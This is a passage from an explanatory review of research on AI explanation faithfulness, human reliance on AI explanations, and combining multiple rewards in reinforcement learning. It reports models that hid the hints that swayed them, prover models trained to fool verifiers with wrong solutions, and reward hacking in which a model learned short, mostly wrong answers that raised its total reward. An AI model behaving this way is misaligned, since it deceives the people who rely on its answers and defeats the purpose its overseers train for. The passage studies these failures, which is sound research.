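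How much accuracy is lost also depends on the form of the model. An additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, is easy to read but can't represent effects that depend on combinations of features. Suppose a drug works only for patients with exactly one of two gene variants, and all four combinations are equally common. An additive model can correctly predict the outcome for at most three of the four combinations. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that such models perform worse when complex interactions dominate, but otherwise remain competitive on tables of data.

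Interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that black boxes were modestly more accurate than decision trees and lists in an experiment on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), David Hand had shown years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision being made.

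The conflict is clearer for language models. One approach makes a model base its answer on a fixed list of named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this often lowers accuracy because the list leaves out useful information.

Another approach trains a model with most of its weights set to zero, so that researchers can trace the few connections behind a particular behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), these sets of connections were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar ability to predict text. Removing more connections made a model easier to understand but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, so developers can avoid part of the loss by building larger models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes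 that training these models takes much more computing power than usual, and that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

### Steps that determine the answer

A developer can leave the model as it is and change how it reaches its answers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach with an early Claude model. In the strictest method, factored decomposition, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each separately without seeing the original question, and then uses those answers to answer the original. In a looser method, the model writes the smaller questions and their answers in one continuous text.

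They compared both methods with an ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

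Higher sensitivity suggests that the model relied more on its stated reasoning. Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on all three tests, but the model got about 50 more questions wrong with it than with ordinary chain of thought. It was still 2.1 points more accurate than showing the model some worked examples and having it answer without written reasoning. With the looser method, the model got only about five more questions wrong and was much more sensitive to inserted mistakes, but biased prompts were more harmful.

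Factored decomposition probably loses accuracy for the same reason it gains faithfulness. The model can't see the original question, so it misses helpful context as well as misleading hints. The net effect on accuracy therefore depends on the prompt. Subtracting the losses in the last row of the table from the accuracies in the first gives rough accuracies of 78% for factored decomposition and 75% for chain of thought when the prompt is biased.

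### Reasoning that others can check

A person who needs to know whether an answer is right may care more about whether the argument holds up than about how the model found the answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check, which they distinguish from explaining a model's thinking. A proof can be easy to verify even if the model reached its conclusion another way, and a faithful account of a model's thinking can be too complicated to follow.

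In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get school mathematics problems right. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

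Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other to keep solutions legible. A small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger prover was rewarded in one role for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another for wrong solutions that convinced it. Each new round of verifier training included the prover's latest misleading solutions, so the verifier was no longer fooled by the same methods.

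After several rounds, the prover had become more accurate, and people could judge its honest solutions about as well as those of the original model. But its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to follow.

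Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models, a solver and a translator. They trained the solver only to find correct answers. The translator then rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. On school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary game.

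Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because the model had to write its proof without first working through the problem. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call the translator faithful, but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. A reader can check the translated argument but can't tell from it how the solver found the answer. The method avoids the loss of accuracy by separating the argument readers see from the process that produced the answer.

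### Training for faithful explanations

Several teams have trained models to explain their own decisions better. These studies cover only small models, and they vary in how well they measured accuracy:

| Study | Change in faithfulness | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doi and colleagues, 2025 | Improved in 15 of 18 comparisons | No significant change |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Usually improved on the test used in training, less reliably on others | Average gain of 6% to 8% on one dataset, almost none on another |
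| Cheah and colleagues, 2026 | Correlation rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66 | Not measured |

Nobody knows a model's true reasons, so Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had to approximate faithful explanations in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They hid each word of a sentence in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model had classified "I hate waking up early" as negative, that word might be "hate". They then trained the model to name the word, hide it, or replace it with one that would change the classification.

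An explanation passed their test if making the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. For the larger of their two models, training on explanations raised the pass rate on a sentiment task from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for hiding it and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Training on the correct classifications instead barely changed these rates or lowered them, so practice at the task doesn't explain the improvement. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for training passed the test only 30% to 44% of the time, probably because changing one word often isn't enough to change an answer.

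Doi and colleagues report that the models' classification accuracy did not change significantly. They had mixed in some of the original training data to keep the models from forgetting other skills, which may have helped.

Cheah and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward of 1 for mentioning an inserted word or hint that had changed its answer, or for not mentioning one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B with inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 with hints about the answer. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but training on one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other.

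They also used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at detecting this influence, but they still failed to mention it when explaining themselves.

The reward applied only to the explanations, so it gave the models no direct reason to change their answers. But the same weights produce both, so the training could still have changed the answers, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether accuracy changed. They also labelled influence during training using the original model's answers, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model's answers moving towards those labels rather than from better disclosure. The explanations became shorter, so they could omit context that readers need. The researchers also warn that the training might affect calibration.

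Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence on accuracy, because they trained the reasoning that comes before the answer and measured accuracy each time. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose in every set-up. On LogiQA, a harder test of logical reasoning, it rose in 17 of 30 set-ups, and the average change was below 0.1%. The training also made the reasoning support the model's final answer more often. The gains on OpenBookQA may come partly from practice on similar questions, but they don't suggest that faithfulness reduces accuracy.

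Comparisons between existing models don't suggest a general conflict either. Mayne and colleagues found that larger Qwen 3 models gave explanations that were more useful for predicting the models' behaviour. Size made no clear difference among the leading companies' models they tested.

### Rewarding explanations that sound right

Developers could more easily reward plausible explanations than faithful ones, because plausibility is easier to measure. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with numerical evaluations, 68 already measured plausibility.

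A plausibility score doesn't depend on how the model made its decision. If a model flags scans because of a hospital's stamp, training on that score would teach it to stop mentioning the stamp, but not to stop using it. Cheah and colleagues see a similar risk in rewarding explanations that lead another model to the correct answer, because those explanations may leave out a bias that drove the decision. More generally, training a model on how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative.

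A plausible explanation can also be faithful if the model decides the way a person would. But when the model is wrong, a more convincing explanation makes the error harder to notice. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its explanations are convincing 60% of the time for both right and wrong answers. Twelve wrong answers then come with a convincing explanation. If training raises both rates to 95% without changing the answers, that number rises to 19. Plausibility would be a better target if explanations were convincing only when the answer was right, but rewarding plausibility alone doesn't bring that about.

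## Do convincing explanations help people decide?

A convincing explanation makes a person more likely to follow an AI's advice, which improves decisions when the advice is right and worsens them when it is wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right and on whether the explanation helps the person tell right advice from wrong.

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from trust, because people may also follow a system to save time or effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

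### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose an AI recommends one of two options and is right with probability A. A person follows right advice at a rate r and wrong advice at a rate w. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right one, so:

accuracy of decisions = A × r + (1 − A) × (1 − w)

An explanation that raises both rates by the same amount, d, changes accuracy by (2A − 1) × d. The table shows this for someone who follows 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice when there is no explanation:

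| Explanation | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Right decisions per 100, AI 80% accurate | Right decisions per 100, AI 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 66 | 60 |
| Persuasive only | 80% | 60% | 72 | 60 |
| Helps tell right from wrong | 80% | 40% | 76 | 70 |

With the 80% accurate AI, the merely persuasive explanation adds eight right decisions and two wrong ones, for a net gain of six. But the person could have got 80 right by always following the AI, without reading any explanations. To do better, they would have to recognise some of the wrong advice. With the 50% accurate AI, the persuasive explanation adds five right decisions and five wrong ones, for no net gain.

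Even at 80%, the gain disappears if following wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, because the two extra mistakes then cancel out the eight extra right decisions.

A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and explains 60% of its right answers convincingly. If it also explains 60% of its wrong answers convincingly, an answer with a convincing explanation still has an 80% chance of being right. If it explains only 30% of its wrong answers convincingly, that chance rises to 89%.

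### Three experiments with small gains

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI, GPT-5.1, was right about 75% of them. Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, which they did 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People's accuracy rose by about 3 points to 65%, still 10 points below the AI's.

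Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. People followed the AI more often when the two verdicts agreed, although the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, people's decisions did not change.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students divide 100 percentage points of probability among five drugs for each of 15 patients, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. When the AI was right, an explanation raised the probability students gave to the correct drug by 6.3 points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered it by 4.9 points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives these effects as +4.3 and −4.6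 points, but that draft's results table has the larger figures given here.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the students must have thought the AI was, given how far they changed their minds. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations acted as if it were 88% accurate. But according to the earlier draft, those who saw no explanation already acted as if it were 84% accurate, so explanations caused only part of the excess trust.

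In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged each image with and without an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model:

| | Prediction only | With written explanation |
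|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Overall change | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations therefore increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. People trusted them more than other kinds of explanation, especially when dermatologists had rated them poor. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the same research, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

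The three experiments produced similar overall gains from explanations, compared with showing the advice alone. The last column applies the same effects to an AI that is right half the time:

| Experiment | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when it was wrong | Overall effect | Overall effect at 50% AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | +4.7 points | −2.3 points | +2.9 points | +1.2 points |
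| Khanna and colleagues | +6.3 points | −4.9 points | +3.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | +4.8 points | −6.5 points | +2.9 points | −0.9 points |

Most of the gain came from the AI's accuracy. The last column is only a rough guide, because people might react differently to an AI they knew was often wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the overall differences between kinds of explanation were not statistically significant.

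### More reliance without better decisions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

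Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but the increases with persuasive explanations were not significant. Marusich and colleagues suggest that the most persuasive explanations may not have convinced people. If an AI is right 70% of the time, following both its right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only 2 points, and this experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. The gain may have been even smaller, because an exploratory analysis suggests that the increase in following the AI was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

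To do better than the AI, people must override some of its mistakes. Among participants who saw only the prediction, 30.0% did better than the AI, compared with 31.2% of those given neutral explanations, 22.5% of those given mildly persuasive ones and 23.8% of those given extremely persuasive ones. Each condition had 80 people, so the drop from the prediction alone to either persuasive condition amounts to five or six people and was not significant.

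Experienced evaluators also followed recommendations more often when these came with written explanations, but they did not make better decisions than with bare recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, found this in a study of how proposals for new ventures are screened. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the 228 evaluators screened real entries to a social innovation challenge run by MIT Solve. Explanations made them particularly likely to follow advice to reject an idea, including ideas that an expert panel wanted to advance. The panel's view is also a judgement, so nobody knows whether the rejected ideas would have succeeded.

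*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes an older experiment in which 320 working students assessed job applicants with an AI's help. Here too, bar graphs of how the AI rated each applicant on each criterion made the students more confident but did not significantly improve their performance.

### Can an explanation reveal a wrong answer?

When an AI is right half the time, following all its advice more often can't raise accuracy, so any improvement must come from telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this design. They showed high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with an AI's answers. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and judged which were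 which. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The argument in favour made people accept more right and wrong answers. Only explanations that gave arguments both for and against an answer clearly made people accept fewer wrong answers, and they helped most when people were not confident that they could solve the problem. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

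Their figures support a weaker conclusion. People who saw the AI's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements, because they accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the difference between 54% and 60% could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are better if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

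### Experts and evidence they can check

People who know a subject have more to compare an explanation with. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever form the explanation took. But their top diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so there were few right answers for wrong advice to change to wrong ones. Medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task, which suggests that expertise also mattered.

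Adding written explanations to the AI's prediction did not make the physicians more accurate. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Physicians who are more confident when they are more likely to be right can better judge when to ask for a second opinion. However, a correlation shows only that confidence and accuracy rise together, so the physicians could still have been overconfident overall.

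Expertise doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. When they saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 76%. When they saw written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Convincing explanations for wrong advice can do the most harm to people who start with the right answer. In the earlier draft of Khanna and colleagues' study, some medical students initially favoured the right drug and then received wrong advice. Afterwards, they gave the right drug an average probability of 35.7% when the advice came without an explanation and 21.3% when it came with one.

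Citations give readers something to check besides the explanation itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about dermatology. The physicians first answered alone, then could revise after seeing an answer from an AI called CORA with extracts from medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Nobody saw the AI's answers without citations, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the citations contributed.

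The physicians also rated whether each citation supported the AI's answer. The table covers cases in which either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both:

| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician adopted its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

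When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supportive citation, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But when the AI's wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up. Where no citation seemed supportive, the AI was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements, but physicians switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only 17 times. These are associations, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

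### When do explanations reduce overreliance?

Other studies report that explanations help. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, had 4,302 people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved performance, but if the AI was usually right, people could have improved just by being persuaded to follow it.

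The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explainable AI. Most of the 34 compared clinicians before and after AI help, or measured how much clinicians agreed with the AI. These designs can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it accompanies. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues cite, separated the two and found that AI predictions improved performance but that adding explanations didn't improve it further.

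Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, many of which tried to improve it with explanations or other changes. They counted seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the review provides little evidence about experts.

Features that help people notice errors look more promising than fluent arguments. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues note that making advice take more effort to accept also reduces overreliance, but demands more work from the user.

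Xu and colleagues found that people were more likely to defer completely to the AI when they saw its advice before forming their own view. Among physicians, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order.

A system can also choose which explanations to show. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending while an algorithm selected which of a language model's analyses they saw. The algorithm was more likely to show analyses that agreed with the AI's recommendation when that recommendation was right. People made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately. The useful information came from the algorithm's selection, so the method depends on how well the algorithm can estimate the right decision.

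Khanna and colleagues propose the simpler rule of showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high. They calculate that this would achieve 70% of the largest possible benefit, compared with 52% for always showing them, but they did not test it on people. The rule would work only if the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Are faithful explanations more useful than plausible ones?

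*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. If a model flags a scan because of a hospital's stamp, a doctor who reads a faithful explanation can reject the answer. But if the model mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma because of its irregular border, a faithful explanation mentions the border, which sounds like a good reason for the diagnosis.

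Faithfulness therefore helps people catch errors only when the true reason looks wrong to them. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 scans wrong, 8 of them because it relied on the stamp. Perfectly faithful explanations would expose those 8 errors but leave the other 12 looking reasonable. They would also cast doubt on any right answers that depended on the stamp.

There is little evidence on whether convincing explanations improve people's decisions, and most of it is indirect. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw each kind separately. That study measured trust, which may not predict what people decide. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, AI models, not people, read the explanations.

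Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people offers another hint. Some participants saw heat maps, which are calculated from the image model and highlight the areas that contributed to its prediction. A separate language model, with no direct access to the image model's reasons, wrote the text explanations afterwards. Heat maps raised accuracy by 9.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15.3 points when it was wrong, almost the same effect as showing the prediction alone. They misled people less than the text did, but they didn't help people spot the AI's errors. Heat maps are harder to read than text, and the researchers did not measure how faithful either kind of explanation was.

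None of these experiments varied faithfulness while keeping plausibility the same. A direct test could use a simple model with a known decision rule, so that researchers would know which explanations were true. Some participants would see the model's real reasons, and others false reasons that independent raters had found equally convincing. If faithfulness helps, the first group should reject more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

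## How should several goals be combined in one training signal?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so a developer who wants a model to be both accurate and brief has to combine two scores into one. The formula can determine how badly the goals conflict. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, and it learned to give nine-token answers that were mostly wrong. When the researchers rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct, the model shortened its answers by a third and lost little accuracy.

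The table shows four common methods for a main reward r₁ and a secondary reward r₂:

| Method | What training maximises | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ | the weights w₁ and w₂ |
| Constraint | average r₁, with average r₂ at least τ | the minimum τ |
| Gated reward | r₁ + r₂ if r₁ is at least t, otherwise r₁ alone | the threshold t |
| Separate normalisation | w₁(r₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(r₂ − m₂)/s₂ | the weights w₁ and w₂ |

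Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a reward over several attempts at the same question. RLCR is a weighted sum, since it subtracts a squared confidence error from a correctness reward. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by gating a reward and then normalising it.

### What a weighted sum can't choose

Suppose a developer can choose between three policies (ways for the model to behave) and rates each on two goals. Policy A scores (1, 0), B scores (0.4, 0.4) and C scores (0, 1). All three are on the Pareto front, because switching from any of them to another lowers the score on one goal.

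With a weight of w on the first goal and 1 − w on the second, A scores w, B scores 0.4 and C scores 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so B never wins. Requiring at least 0.35 on each goal leaves only B.

No choice of weights selects B, because B lies below the straight line between A and C. If B scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, equal weights would select it.

A model could also choose between A and C by coin toss on each question. It would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both goals. This is a good solution if only the averages matter. But if A's answers are right but unreadable and C's are readable but wrong, no answer is both right and readable.

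### Minimum levels and adjustable penalties

To impose a minimum during training, developers usually add a penalty and adjust its size. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard approach. With one constraint, the model maximises:

average r₁ + λ × (average r₂ − τ)

After each step, the algorithm updates the multiplier λ, which can't fall below zero:

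new λ = max(0, λ + η × (τ − average r₂))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. With η at 1 and a minimum of 0.8, a model score of 0.7 raises λ by 0.1, so the second goal counts for more in the next step. A score of 0.9 lowers λ by 0.1. *HIPO* (2026) uses this method to make a model as useful as possible to its user while keeping a minimum level of compliance with the developer's instructions.

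With this method, nobody has to guess the right size of the penalty in advance, as they do with a fixed penalty such as the one in the courtroom persuasion experiments. If the model meets a constraint with room to spare, the penalty for that constraint ends up at zero. *CAPO* (2026), which applies the method to the written instructions of AI agents, found that fixed weights and fixed penalties did not reliably keep agents within their limits across different kinds of task.

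The developer still has to choose the minimum, which determines the trade-off. When *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) loosened a limit on harmful output, the model became more helpful but also more harmful.

An adjustable penalty also doesn't always find the policy that the minimum would select. Suppose training maximises the first goal with a minimum of 0.35 on the second. At any given λ, the three policies score:

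- A: 1 − 0.35λ
- B: 0.4 + 0.05λ
- C: 0.65λ

A wins when λ is below 1, and C wins when it is above 1. B never wins, because at any fixed λ the formula is still a weighted sum. Training would swing between A, which breaks the constraint and raises λ, and C, which meets it easily and lowers λ.

*ConstrainedSQL* (2025) notes that the penalty and the constraint are equivalent only in certain cases, such as convex problems. It also proves that the difference between them depends mainly on how far the model is from being able to represent every possible policy. A model that could represent every policy could use A on 65% of questions and C on 35%, averaging 0.65 on the first goal and 0.35 on the second. That average exactly meets the minimum for the second goal, although most answers would score zero on it.

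### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO, the training algorithm that made models overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, normalises rewards within each group of attempts at the same question. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), a team led by NVIDIA, show that this order loses information. In their example, a model makes two attempts at a question and can earn two rewards of 0 or 1 for each, so every attempt has a total of 0, 1 or 2:

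| Totals of the two attempts | Signal after normalising the total | Signal after normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

An attempt that meets both goals should get a stronger training signal than one that meets only one, but normalising the total reward makes the two signals equal. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so meeting the second goal adds another 0.71. It then rescales the signals across the whole batch of questions, which keeps their relative sizes.

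GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between attempts. Liu and colleagues give a second example in which three attempts each have a total of 1, but two earn it from the first reward and the third earns it from the second. They point out that normalising the total gives no signal, whereas normalising each reward separately gives two. But these two signals are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

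The team trained three models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, the hardest of five tests:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Answers over the limit: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
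| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Across the three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. GDPO therefore reduced the accuracy loss from the length limit, but all three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training.

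GDPO also did better than GRPO when models learned to use software tools. Averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also distinguish the two cases in the first table, but the model trained that way never produced the right format.

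Adding a goal under GDPO can still worsen results on another. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors to rewards for passing tests and staying short, the share of programs with errors fell on all four programming benchmarks, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them. But the pass rate also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

### What normalisation does to the weights

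Dividing each reward by its standard deviation changes its effective weight. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out that GDPO gives more influence to a reward that varies little. If a style score ranges only from 0.98 to 1.00 across a group of attempts, normalisation stretches those differences until they matter as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The effect is small for yes-or-no rewards.

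Rewards that rise and fall together cause another problem, because adding them counts their shared variation once for each reward. For example, two identical rewards with weights of 1 and 0.3 act as one reward with a weight of 1.3. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the overlap before adding the rewards. With three or four rewards, this raised the training reward by almost 4% compared with GDPO but did not improve accuracy on new questions.

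Their correction can even make a goal count negatively. For two rewards with weights a and b, this happens to the one with the smaller weight when the rewards' correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment where correctness and format were almost perfectly correlated, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Two other papers propose changes to GDPO. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that uneven or tied rewards can concentrate most of the signal on a single attempt. It proposes normalising by rank as well as size to spread the signal out. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that GDPO applies every reward to the whole response. Their method directs each reward to the relevant tokens, much as DCPO does for reasoning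 and confidence.

### How adding rewards can lower accuracy

Rewards that are each sensible on their own can still add up to a total that favours bad answers. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace this to two steps in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. First, when the rewards have equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format, so the algorithm treats them the same. Second, the model learns whatever is easiest. Once nearly all its attempts are short, well formatted and wrong, there are few correct ones left to reinforce.

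They observed this in a model trained with equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%.

Li and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified model. Suppose a bare guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, while a full solution is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity are weighted equally, the average reward is 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 for guessing and 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 for a full solution. Training therefore converges on guessing, even if the model initially gives mostly full solutions. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some reward for meeting only one goal, provided that the secondary goal is easier to achieve.

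Giving correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1 reverses the order, so the guess scores 0.19 and the solution 0.83. But GRPO can undo the effect of this weighting on hard questions. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong and two are short, the short ones get 0.1 and the others get 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns that small gap into the same signal that a brevity weight of 1 would produce.

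Li and colleagues compared all four methods on difficult mathematics problems, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both right and short |
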